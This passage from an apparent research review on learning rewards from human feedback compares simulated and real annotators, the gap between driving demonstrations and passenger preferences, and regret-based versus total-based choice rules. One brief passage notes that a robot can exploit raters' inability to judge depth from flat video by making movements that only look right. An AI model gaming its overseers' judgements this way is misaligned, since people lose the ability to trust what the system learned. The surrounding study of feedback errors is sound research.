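ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

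Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1 and opposite rankings give −1. If a simulator ranks five methods correctly except for swapping the best two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.90. Swapping the worst two also gives 0.90, although that mistake wouldn't affect anyone who only wants the best method.

Comparing only two methods is a weak test of a simulator's rankings, because a random ordering would be right half the time. With three methods, a random ordering would be right one time in six, and with four, one time in 24. R4 and the group interface both kept their lead with real people, which supports those methods, but each comparison involved only two methods and so is weak evidence that the simulator would rank others correctly.

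*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), the best-known example of a larger test, simulates people who compare answers from language models, and uses those comparisons to train and evaluate other models. To make the simulated annotators disagree with each other as people do, Dubois and colleagues created 13 of them by prompting several language models in different ways. They also reversed a quarter of the training labels at random. The simulated annotators agreed with the human majority about 65% of the time, compared with 66% for individual people.

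The methods ranked almost the same in simulation as they did when people supplied the feedback and judged the results, with a rank correlation of 0.98. For comparison, swapping two neighbours in a ranking of eight methods gives 0.976. However, including very weak and very strong methods raises the correlation because they are easy to order. The correlation can therefore be high even if the simulator is unreliable for the top two or three methods, which are the ones people need to choose between.

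With human feedback, training too hard on the learned reward eventually made the language model's answers worse. The varied, noisy simulated annotators reproduced this decline, but a single GPT-4 annotator with one prompt did not. A more consistent simulated human can therefore be a worse model of people, because it fails to reproduce a problem caused by their disagreements.

Agreement on individual labels is easier to measure than agreement on rankings, but it can be a poor guide to how well an agent will learn. Luu and colleagues checked VOTP's labels against the true reward. In the task of sweeping a puck into a hole, only 67% were correct, yet the agent scored 57.6, compared with 59.0 when the program labeled all the pairs correctly. In the drawer task, 97% were correct, but the agent scored 71.2, compared with 80.4 with the program's labels. The scores varied considerably between runs,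 so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, which pairs are mislabeled probably matters as well as how many, since a wrong label on two nearly equal clips does little harm.

This matters for language models that stand in for human raters. The simulated users in *PRISM-X* shared people's preference for long responses but had a much stronger bias towards certain positions on the screen. The position bias may be the less serious problem when ranking learning methods, because it mostly adds noise and favours no method if each method's responses appear equally often in every position. A preference for long responses favours whichever method produces them, wherever they appear on the screen. Simulated users who share this preference might rank methods much as people do, but both rankings could reward length at the expense of what people want from an answer.

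For robots, the stand-in has to judge images or video. Luu and colleagues note that rewards taken directly from models that process images and text are often noisy and inconsistent, and that asking such models for feedback works well only with carefully written prompts. If a new prompt changes the ranking of the methods, that ranking partly reflects the prompt, much as the result on Ant partly reflected one sentence in the contractors' instructions. Researchers can check for this with little effort by repeating the simulation with several prompts before they recruit anyone.

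## How people's demonstrations differ from what they say they prefer

Suppose a person drives at 70 miles per hour on an open road but wants an automated car to drive them at 60. Their demonstrations are steady and skilful, and each extra one makes a learner more confident in the wrong speed. If they ride in two cars and pick the slower one, their comparison contradicts their demonstrations. Several studies of automated driving have looked for this kind of systematic gap by recording how people drive and then finding out how they like to be driven.

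### Passengers in their own style

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, asked 15 students to drive a 9.6-mile route in a desktop simulator. On a later day, the students rode as passengers through parts of the route in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The students did not know that one of the styles was their own, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to keep them from recognizing it.

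The researchers scored each style for defensiveness, using features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. People's favourite styles were significantly more defensive than their own (p = 0.012). Taken individually, two of the four driving tests showed a significant difference: changing lanes with a fast car approaching, and stopping at a light before a left turn. In another test, a lane change around a slowing car, people on average chose a style more aggressive than their own. Several had left more room than even the defensive car did. One said of their own driving, "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably."

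The overall result is weaker than its p-value implies. Nine of the 15 people preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tests. The analysis also treats about 60 choices as independent, although they came from only 15 people. If each person's four differences were correlated at only 0.25, the result would no longer be significant.

The students were also poor at recognizing their own driving. On each test, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which one that was. Random guessing among the four styles would be wrong 75% of the time, so they did only somewhat better than chance. The driver in the example might say they want a car that drives like them when they want one that goes 60. Anyone who relied on that answer would wrongly conclude that the demonstrations at 70 showed what the driver wanted.

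### Later studies on both sides

The closest replication used a simulator that moves, so people could feel the bends. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) secretly recorded how 32 people steered along a rural road. The participants then rode along the same road with a replay of their own steering, a passive style, a sporty style, and one that kept to the centre of the lane. Average satisfaction was 8.3 out of 10 for the passive style and 7.0 for the replay (p < 0.001). Only 18% clearly recognized the replay as their own. The car controlled its own speed even while people steered, so the study can't show whether they would have wanted to go slower.

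*MAVERIC* (2023) trained a neural network to imitate the highway driving of 24 people, who then rode with the imitation and with more cautious and more aggressive versions of it. More than a quarter preferred the cautious version, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one. People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive version as more competent and trustworthy than the imitation. These correlations were exploratory, but they suggest that a uniform correction, such as subtracting a fixed amount from every demonstrated speed, would not suit everyone.

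Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let 14 people adjust an automated car until they were comfortable with it. With their chosen settings, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they did, stayed closer to the centre of the lane, and left a longer gap to the car ahead. But the control panel shown in the paper has only three settings: when to start overtaking, how hard to accelerate sideways, and when to move back into the lane. Some of the smoothness may come from the controller rather than from people's choices.

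Shah and colleagues also report that people's preferences were often the inverse of their manual driving. They based this on the cosine similarity between the two, which was mostly negative. If they standardized the manual and automated data together, negative values could arise just because everyone's preferences differed from their driving in the same direction, even if the fastest driver still chose the fastest automated car.

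The main counter-evidence comes from a study on a real motorway, *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (2023). Vasile, Seitz and colleagues asked 42 Mercedes-Benz employees to drive half of a route without any instructions about style, then to drive back as they would want an automated car to drive. The researchers scored aggressiveness from 0 to 1, based on top speed, distance to the car ahead and time above the speed limit. The averages were 0.38 for normal driving and 0.36 for the desired style (p = 0.272). The 95% interval for the difference is roughly −0.02 to 0.06, so a large average shift is unlikely.

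The same people then rode in a cautious car that scored 0.18, and 26 of the 42 named it as a style they would like. This is weak evidence that people couldn't demonstrate what they would enjoy as passengers, because 23 of the 42 already drove much like the car. As few as three of the 26 may have chosen a style clearly more cautious than their own. People whose driving resembled the car's found it more comfortable than faster drivers did (2.26 against 1.83, on a scale from −3 to 3). This may be because people prefer their own style, or because faster drivers are harder to please.

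Research on overtaking at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) has also had mixed results. According to Vasile and colleagues, participants in Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues (2016), *Should my car drive as I do?*, preferred their own driving style. In a related study, *Should my vehicle drive as I do?*, 35 people rated their own style against four typical ones. Many liked their own, but not everyone did, and not in every situation.

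Together, these studies make it likely that some people want to be driven differently from how they drive, often more cautiously. They don't support applying the same correction to everyone, or even to one person in every situation.

### What a learner makes of 70 and 60

The size of the problem for fusion depends on how much weight the learner gives to demonstrations. Suppose the reward for travelling at speed v, when the preferred speed is w, is

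−(v − w)²/50

Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, demonstrated speeds should then scatter around w with a standard deviation of 5. If the learner starts with a flat prior over w, one demonstration at 70 gives a 95% range for w of about 60 to 80. After 25 demonstrations that average 70, the range is 68 to 72.

Now add comparisons between rides, which put the preferred speed at 60 with a standard deviation of 2. The fused estimates follow from the same precision weighting as in the earlier calculation of biased fusion:

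| Assumed β for demonstrations | Fused speed, 25 demonstrations | Fused speed, 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0 | 69.4 |
| 0.1 | 62.9 | 66.2 |
| 0.01 | 60.4 | 61.4 |

A lower β moves the estimate towards 60, but only because the comparisons happen to match what the person wants. With demonstrations alone, the estimate stays at 70 for every β. When both are used, adding more demonstrations moves the estimate part of the way back towards 70. A very low β also discards correct information from the demonstrations, such as which lane to use or how to take a bend.

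Whether a better repair exists depends on why the person demonstrated 70.

### Limits of control

The person may have been aiming for 60. With an imprecise pedal and a screen that gives little sense of speed, they could reach 70 without noticing.

The driving studies show signs of such problems. In Basu and colleagues' pilot tests, the steering was too sensitive and the brake not sensitive enough. One person recognized their own driving because they had braked too early and stopped at the intersection. A reward learner could infer from this that the person preferred to stop early. The researchers adjusted the controls before the main study, but people with a year or less of driving experience still struggled with the simulator. Haselberger and colleagues note that simulators without motion can lead people to drive too fast. The people who taught the Fetch arm for DemPref also had trouble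 controlling it with a keyboard.

Haselberger and colleagues' results suggest roughly how much control might matter. In their lane-centring style, a computer steered smoothly within average human limits on acceleration, so the driving wasn't especially cautious. It scored 7.9 for satisfaction, compared with 7.0 for the replay and 8.3 for the passive style. Smoother steering could therefore account for about 1.0 of the 1.4 points between the passive style and the replay. This is an upper estimate, because the lane-centring car also took a different line through bends, and its advantage over the replay in satisfaction was not significant.

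Random errors in a driver's speed are easier to handle than consistent ones. They average out over many demonstrations, and a lower β correctly accounts for them in the learner's model. Adding Gaussian noise to an expert's states and actions, as Metz and colleagues' generator does, can also imitate the scatter, but not its effect on where the car goes next. If the pedal consistently adds ten to the driver's preferred speed of 60, however, the noisy expert is still the wrong model, because its speeds would average 60 instead of 70.

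Calibration can detect a faulty pedal. If the experimenter asks a person to drive at 60 and they average 70, with a scatter of 3, the best-fitting β is 25/(10² + 3²), or about 0.23. This makes the learner suitably cautious, but it would be better to subtract 10 from the observed speeds, since that part of the error is constant.

Limits on how well people can control a system also affect their corrections. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, let 43 people override an automated car's speed on a simulated rural road. The researchers assumed that people react late and overcorrect, so their program starts the correction up to three seconds earlier and averages the corrected speed with the speed the car had planned.

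If the car is driving at 50 and the person presses the pedal until it reaches 70, the car does the next drive at 60. A person who wanted 60 will leave it there, but one who wanted 70 will press again, and the car will move to 65. Repeated drives let the person reject a wrong estimate of their preferred speed, which a fixed set of demonstrations does not allow.

Satisfaction with the car's speed rose from 3.1 to 4.1 out of 5 when the car learned from the corrections, and the share of time people spent correcting it fell from 55% to 23%. However, everyone tried the ordinary car first. No group tried a car that copied the pedal corrections exactly, so the study supports learning from corrections in general but can't show that averaging them is better than copying them.

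### Driving to teach

People may also demonstrate a speed of 70 because they know the car is learning. If it has been driving at 50, a person who wants 60 might drive at 70 to show that it should go faster.

Exaggerating can be a sensible strategy. If the learner starts with a belief centred on 50 and weights it the same as one demonstration, then driving at 70 moves the centre to 60, where the person wants it. A second demonstration at 70 would move it to 63. Lowering β for demonstrations makes the problem worse, because the person then has to exaggerate more. With a tenth of the original β, the first demonstration moves the estimate only from 50 to 52.

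In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) model a teacher who, at every step, estimates what the robot believes and gives the example that should improve its performance most. The usual Boltzmann model does not account for this, since it treats each demonstration as an attempt to do the task well, whatever the learner already believes.

In one of their user studies, Huang and colleagues had 87 people teach a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins with as few examples as possible. In some versions, the learner showed which bin it expected the person's example to go into before the example went into the correct one. They found that this feedback could change how people taught and make the learner more accurate. So the examples people give can depend on what they think the learner knows.

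However, this isn't evidence that people exaggerate, because they could choose which object to show but the program always moved it to the correct bin. Choosing which examples to show does little harm to an ordinary learner, since the Boltzmann rule only gives the probability of an action in the situation where it occurred. A driver who demonstrates only sharp bends can still give correct information about them, but would mislead the learner by taking them at the wrong speed to make a point.

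The motorway study suggests that trying to teach doesn't always change people's demonstrations much. Asking people to show how an automated car should drive changed their average score by only 0.02. But no learner was reacting to them, so they had no slow car to correct and little reason to exaggerate.

Adding noise to an expert's driving can't reproduce teaching, because the noise doesn't depend on the learner's current estimate. A simulation would need a teacher that tracks this estimate, aims beyond the target when the estimate is too low, and stops once it is right. A learner that combines feedback types would also have to distinguish teaching from ordinary driving, since a demonstration at 70 indicates a preference for 60 if the person was teaching, but possibly 70 if they were just driving.

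### Wanting something different as a passenger

The third explanation is that the person likes driving at 70 but being driven at 60, and neither preference is a mistake. Basu and colleagues cite older research in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control.

People seem partly aware of this. Vasile and colleagues asked participants to rate their own driving from calm (1) to sporty (5), first as they saw it and then as a passenger would. The averages were 2.62 and 2.90 (p = 0.009), a small difference that suggests people expect their driving to feel sportier to a passenger.

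This cause is the most troublesome for fusion because the usual check, measuring β on known rewards as Ghosal and colleagues do, makes the error worse. The check can detect clumsy driving, but not that someone wants different things in different roles. If an experimenter assigns a goal of 60, this person can drive at 60, with a scatter of 3. The best-fitting β is then 25/3², or about 2.8, so the learner treats demonstrations as very reliable. When the person later drives as they like, 25 demonstrations at 70 move the fused estimate to 69.2, even further from 60 than with β = 1.

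Adding noise to expert driving won't reproduce this conflict either, because the expert maximizes the same reward that determines the comparisons. Both feedback types therefore indicate a preferred speed of 60. To simulate the conflict, a program would need to use one preferred speed for demonstrations and another for comparisons between rides, and measure regret against the second.

Some simulations make a conflict between demonstrations and preferences impossible. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) builds its simulated human from recordings of manual driving on a test track, so the simulated passenger prefers the style in which somebody drove. This is convenient for testing how quickly a learner finds a preference, but it assumes an answer to the question Basu and colleagues asked, which was whether people want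 an autonomous car to drive as they do.

### Telling the causes apart

Some of the measured gap may come from how the experiments were designed. Basu and colleagues offered only four styles, and on one test even their defensive car left less room than several participants did. Those participants could choose a style more cautious than their own only if the other participant's style happened to be more cautious. Haselberger and colleagues compared a polished controller with a raw recording of someone driving in an unfamiliar simulator. When people drove a real car with ordinary controls on the motorway, their demonstrations of how they wanted to be driven barely differed from their normal driving.

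Researchers may also get different results depending on whether people rate a ride without knowing whose driving style it is, choose a style from a list, or demonstrate one themselves. Haselberger and colleagues add that people may accept more aggressive driving once they trust the technology. If so, someone who prefers 60 on the first ride might prefer 70 after a few months.

Two extra measurements would separate the three causes in the driving example. In both, the person drives for themselves and knows that nothing is learning from them. They use the pedals in one, and in the other they steer but set the speed with an accurate dial:

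| Why they demonstrated 70 | Speed with pedals | Speed with dial |
|---|---|---|
| The pedals took them past 60 | 70 | 60 |
| They were exaggerating to teach | 60 | 60 |
| They like to drive faster than they like to ride | 70 | 70 |

The experimenters would also need blind rides at several speeds, some above and some below the person's own. If a person's favourite speed changes whenever the range changes, the preference depends on the speeds offered. People should drive the same stretch of road under each instruction, in random order. On the motorway, everyone drove normally on the way out and demonstrated the driving they wanted on the way back, so the road and the order changed along with the instruction.

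Repeated driving can separate habit from random error. *Should My Vehicle Drive As I Do?* (Käthner, 2017) presents a design in which each driver overtakes 25 times in the same situation. The researchers then look for one representative manoeuvre and invite the driver back three months later. Replaying that manoeuvre would be fairer than replaying a single attempt, which might include a slip the driver would never repeat on purpose.

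None of these driving studies trained a learner on both people's demonstrations and their choices as passengers, so the harm from conflict between the two remains unmeasured. A direct test would train one car on both types of feedback and another on the choices alone, then have the same people ride in each without knowing which was which.

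## How people's comparisons and ratings differ from the assumed choice rule

A person comparing clips of two rides doesn't use the pedal, so its imprecision can't distort the answer. But learning from these answers still requires a rule for how people choose, and most learning algorithms use the rule that people add up the reward in each clip and usually pick the higher total. An and colleagues suggest that people may instead judge a clip by only one part of it, though they didn't test this. Other experiments have found that several things besides the total affect people's answers.

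### Totals and regret

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and every step gives a reward of −1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual rule predicts that people will pick each half the time.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how good the robot's decisions were. They measure this by the regret of the clip, which is the reward that the robot's moves have put out of reach:

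regret of a clip = V\*(first state) − [reward in the clip + V\*(last state)]

V\* is the total reward still available from a state if the robot acts optimally. Five steps from the goal, it is −5. After two steps towards the goal, the robot has collected −2 and can still get −3, so the regret is 0. After two steps away, it has also collected −2 but can get −7 at best, so the regret is 4. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule applied to regret predicts that 98% of the time people will pick the clip that moves towards the goal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) illustrates the difference with a similar pair of clips, in which both total −2 and the worse one has a regret of 4.

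The two rules can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. A second car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. If a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −50, the first car has the higher total, 0 compared with −1. But its regret is about 50, while the second car's is 0 if a scrape was the best possible outcome. A scripted oracle that adds up rewards would prefer the first car, and so would B-Pref's myopic teacher, since both ignore what happens after the clip.

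The rules agree when actions have predictable results and both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task. They differ most when the important rewards come late, as in chess or football.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

To find out which rule describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a game in which they drove a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, and some squares had coins that added $1 or roadblocks that subtracted $1. Participants practised the game, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

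Each rule's score is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to these answers, so lower is better. Random guessing scores 0.69, totals scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. The geometric mean probability of an answer was therefore 54% under totals and 57% under regret. Regret describes people's answers better, but it leaves much of their behaviour unexplained. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because people could also answer "same", and no rule can score better than 0.69 on those answers.

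A second analysis does not rely on the overall fit. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it started (rank correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). So they took into account what was likely to happen next.

Using the right rule also helped the learner. With training sets of about 18 to 91 answers, reward functions learned under the regret rule led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the totals rule. With about 180 answers or more, both rules always gave near-optimal results, although the regret rule usually did slightly better.

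The learner that used totals needed extra comparisons to do this well. Suppose we add 2 to the reward for every step in the robot example, so that each step's reward is 1 instead of -1. The totals of two clips of equal length still differ by the same amount, so people who compare totals would give the same answers. But the best policy is now to wander forever and never reach the goal. Knox and colleagues therefore collected comparisons in which one clip ended early, which reveal whether a step is good or bad in itself. Without them, the learner did worse than a van that moved at random.

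They also proved that an unlimited number of answers based on regret always identifies a reward function whose best policies are correct, while answers based on totals sometimes can't. Regret again did better in simulations on 100 random versions of the game, where each rule was used both to generate answers and to learn from them. A simulated human that compares totals is therefore less informative as well as less realistic, at least in games like this.

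The evidence is limited to one game with predictable moves, and the participants knew the rewards exactly. The regret rule also assumes that people can recognize the best course of action, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. Knox and colleagues made the best moves in their game difficult to spot, so the rule did not depend on ideal conditions, but people watching a robot with many joints may have even less idea of what was possible.

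Nor does a learner that wrongly assumes totals necessarily learn the wrong behaviour. When moves have predictable results, the regret of a single step satisfies

−regret = reward + V\*(next state) − V\*(current state)

This is the true reward plus potential shaping, which doesn't change the best policy. In the robot example, the learner would assign 0 to steps towards the goal and −2 to steps away, instead of −1 to both, but the robot would still go to the goal.

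Combining feedback types could remove this protection. If comparisons mostly cover moves towards the goal and another feedback type covers moves away from it, the learned reward may reward the agent for reaching a good position without penalizing it for leaving, as seems to have happened with the contractors' labels in Pong.

### Teaching people to follow the rule

If people don't follow the learner's rule, another option is to change how they answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. They compared several groups with control groups that answered in the ordinary way:

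| What the experimenters changed | People per group | Answers closer to totals? | Answers closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the total or regret beside each clip | 39 to 43 | yes, p < 0.01 | yes, p < 0.01 |
| Trained people to use one rule | 10 | yes, p < 0.01 | yes, p < 0.01 |
| Trained them, then switched to a different game | 10 | yes, p < 0.01 | no |
| Changed only the question | 9 | yes, p < 0.05 | slightly, not significant |
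| Changed only the question, in a game with random events | 10 | not tested | slightly, not significant |

The first method is a proof of concept, since nobody can display a clip's true reward when the aim is to learn it. Participants weren't told to use the displayed numbers, but the numbers still influenced them.

Training people to use a rule is more practical. Participants learned to calculate either the total or the regret and practised on 18 pairs, with explanations for 12 of them. Those taught to use totals agreed with their rule less often than those taught to use regret (4.2 against 6.3 on a seven-point scale). This fits the earlier evidence that regret is closer to how people naturally judge clips.

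In a second game, about a spaceship, training in regret had no measurable effect, but people without any training already followed the regret rule more closely than people trained in totals followed the totals rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret in a new game was also tiring. Participants trained in regret found it harder to concentrate (2.4 against 1.2 out of 7, where higher is harder) and felt less able to work out the quantity they had learned (4.6 against 6.0).

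Changing the wording of the control groups' question, "Which path do you prefer?", had smaller effects. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers towards totals, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" moved them only slightly towards regret. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to random places, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved answers significantly towards regret, although the researchers had meant it to encourage a different rule.

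The p-values make the results of the small experiments look more certain than they are. The tests compare individual answers, up to 500 per group, which came from only nine or ten people. If answers from the same person have a correlation of just 0.1, 500 answers from ten people contain about as much information as 85 independent ones. The experimenters also excluded people for inattention or poor understanding, including nine of the 19 trained in totals but only one of the 11 trained in regret. Training in regret may have helped people understand the game, or the people who remained in each group may have differed in other ways.

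Training people to follow a rule doesn't guarantee a better reward function either. Participants trained to compare totals followed the rule closely, yet the reward functions learned from their answers were comparatively poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this is because totals can't always identify the right reward. Designers may do better to assume regret and leave people's natural judgement alone than to train people in a rule that suits the software.

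### Feedback that depends on the learner

Both rules assume that the same clip always deserves the same judgement. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this for praise and criticism by asking people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal in a grid. People responded more favourably to the same behaviour when the dog had previously done worse than when it had previously done better.

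One way to model people's feedback is to subtract what the learner usually achieves from what it has just achieved. Suppose a dog takes a route worth 5. If it usually achieves 2, it gets feedback of +3, and if it usually achieves 8, it gets −3. A dog that always takes the best route gets 0. If a learner treats this feedback as a fixed reward, its reward for good behaviour will shrink as it improves, and it may start to treat that behaviour as no longer valuable.

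Comparisons should suffer less from this problem than ratings because, when two clips start in the same situation, the person's expectations are the same for both and mostly cancel out. Timing also matters when a learner combines the two types of feedback. If people rate clips early in training and compare them later, the ratings reflect lower standards than a learner with fixed thresholds assumes.

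Kharyal and colleagues allowed for changing standards in some of their simulations. Their simulated raters first sorted poor clips into finely separated classes, then merged those classes when better clips appeared. But the evidence they cite for such shifts comes from research on how patients judge their quality of life. Their own user study couldn't measure how people respond to a learner's progress, because participants rated a fixed set of clips and no agent was improving.

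People may also answer differently just because they know a system is learning from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues (2024, 2025) in which people did this, sometimes going against their own judgement to teach the system a norm they considered desirable. The driver who exaggerates to make an automated car go faster is a similar case.

### Choices under risk

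Another assumption is that people value an uncertain option at its average reward. Kwon, Bıyık and colleagues (2020) challenged it in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*. Given a choice between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130, people tend to take the $100, even though the gamble is worth $104 on average.

No positive β can explain why most people would choose a certain $100 over a gamble with a higher average payoff. Under the Boltzmann rule, people choose the option with the higher average at least half of the time, however unreliable they are. If 70% of people take the certain $100, the best-fitting β is zero, so calibration would lead the learner to treat these fairly consistent answers as random and ignore them.

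Kwon and colleagues modelled people's choices with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort probabilities and react differently to gains and losses. For example, if someone treats an 80% chance of winning $130 as a 70% chance, the gamble is worth only $91 to them, so it makes sense for them to take a certain $100 instead. In user studies on driving and on stacking cups with a robot, this model predicted people's choices better than the Boltzmann rule did. The participants were choosing what to do, so the result applies more directly to demonstrations than to comparisons of finished clips.

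When people compare finished clips, they have already seen how a gamble turned out. Someone who judges by total reward prefers a clip in which a lottery ticket wins, while someone who judges by regret prefers one in which nobody bought a ticket, because buying it was a bad decision. Knox and colleagues think people can use either standard and that instructions can influence which one they use. The tunnel experiment supports this only weakly.

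### Haste, fatigue and misunderstanding

Survey researchers have documented many other influences on people's answers, and Kaufmann and colleagues reviewed which of them might affect reward learning. People may prefer the first or last option on a list, agree with whatever a question suggests, or satisfice, giving an answer that is good enough to move on. They may also judge a clip more harshly after an excellent one. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured such response biases in reward learning. One of the closest examples was an experiment on labelling hate speech, which found some sign that people judged items by contrast with earlier ones.

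The effect of satisficing depends on how the interface places the clips. Suppose someone clicks the left-hand clip without thinking on 10% of questions. If the program places clips at random, these clicks are random answers, which Christiano and colleagues' learner already allows for. But if the program always puts the newer clip on the left, the clicks bias the comparisons towards newer behaviour.

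Reward learning research had also not measured fatigue. Survey studies have found severe changes in how people answer late in a long session, and some people give answers that they expect will spare them further questions. Later work on reward learning offers only indirect evidence. The people who rated 100 clips for Kharyal and colleagues reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. In the spaceship game study, some participants reported trouble concentrating in a questionnaire at the end. Neither study reports whether people's answers got worse during the session.

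When feedback types are fused, a decline in accuracy during a session would be easy to mistake for a difference between the types. Suppose someone gives 5% wrong answers at the beginning of a session and 20% at the end, on pairs that differ by one unit of reward. The corresponding β falls from 2.9 to 1.4. If all the comparisons come last, this person will appear to be bad at comparisons. People may also improve with practice, which would cause the opposite mistake. Asking for different feedback types in random order would help separate these effects from real differences between the types.

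Two experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide better measurements of misunderstanding. In the experiment on training, they excluded 19 of 49 participants for failing a test about the game or preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep. In the experiment on wording, they excluded 33 of 60. These participants were paid and had just completed a tutorial on a simple game. Excluding them is reasonable when comparing choice rules, but the published results therefore describe people who understood the task, whereas a robot in someone's home can't exclude an owner who misunderstands.

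### Disagreement between people

People who understand the task can still disagree. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an early study of language models by Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in which people chose the best of four texts, so random choices would agree 25% of the time. The researchers and the workers they had hired agreed on only 38% of answers in a sentiment task and 46% in a summarization task. The researchers agreed with one another 60% of the time on a small sample. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a finding by Buyl and colleagues (2025) that people who apply principles such as "helpful" and "harmless" interpret them differently.

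Kharyal and colleagues let participants decide how many classes to use when rating clips of robots. Participants chose anywhere from 4 to 12, so a 4 could be the top mark on one person's scale and a poor one on another's. People also gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns, perhaps because they noticed qualities that the benchmark's reward leaves out. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each person, which avoids mixing their scales. A learner that pools ratings from several people would need to estimate each person's thresholds.

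Errors that everyone makes, such as those caused by the display, are more troublesome than disagreement, which is at least visible in the data. Kaufmann and colleagues mention an experiment in which people couldn't judge depth from a flat video, so the learned reward didn't capture what they wanted. A robot can exploit this by finding movements that only look right. People watching the same video are likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement isn't evidence that they are correct. As with the misjudged gripper height, a second feedback type given on the same screen would probably not expose the mistake.

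### Measured departures and injected errors

The table below lists departures from the usual choice rule next to the closest errors that researchers have built into simulated humans. A dash means that none of these studies measured the property. The last column is empty because each study looked at one kind of response. The driving studies compared people's demonstrations with their preferences, but they didn't test whether any of these departures carry over from one feedback type to another.

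| Departure | Nearest injected error | Does it have a direction? | Does it change over a session? | Do people share it? | Does it appear in the same person's other feedback types? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging by regret, Knox and colleagues | ratings based on an expert's expectations, Metz and colleagues | yes, towards good decisions and good final positions | – | yes, on average | – |
| Judging against earlier behaviour, MacGlashan and colleagues | rating classes that change as the agent improves, Kharyal and colleagues | yes, more favourable after poor behaviour | yes, as the learner's behaviour changes | yes, on average | – |
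| Avoiding risk, Kwon and colleagues | pessimism in planning, Chan and colleagues | yes, towards certain outcomes | – | yes, on average | – |
| Responding to the wording of the question, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | none | yes, depending on the wording | – | yes, on average, but the effects are small | – |
| Misunderstanding the task or not paying attention, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | 10% flips, Lee and colleagues | – | – | by 39% and 55% of recruits in two experiments | – |
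| Using different rating scales, Kharyal and colleagues | ratings moved up or down one class, Kharyal and colleagues | differs between people | – | no | – |
| Disagreeing about the best text, Ziegler and colleagues | 13 differently prompted annotators, Dubois and colleagues | – | – | no | – |
| Satisficing, fatigue and order effects, Kaufmann and colleagues | 10% flips, Lee and colleagues | in surveys, yes for some | in surveys, yes for fatigue | – | – |
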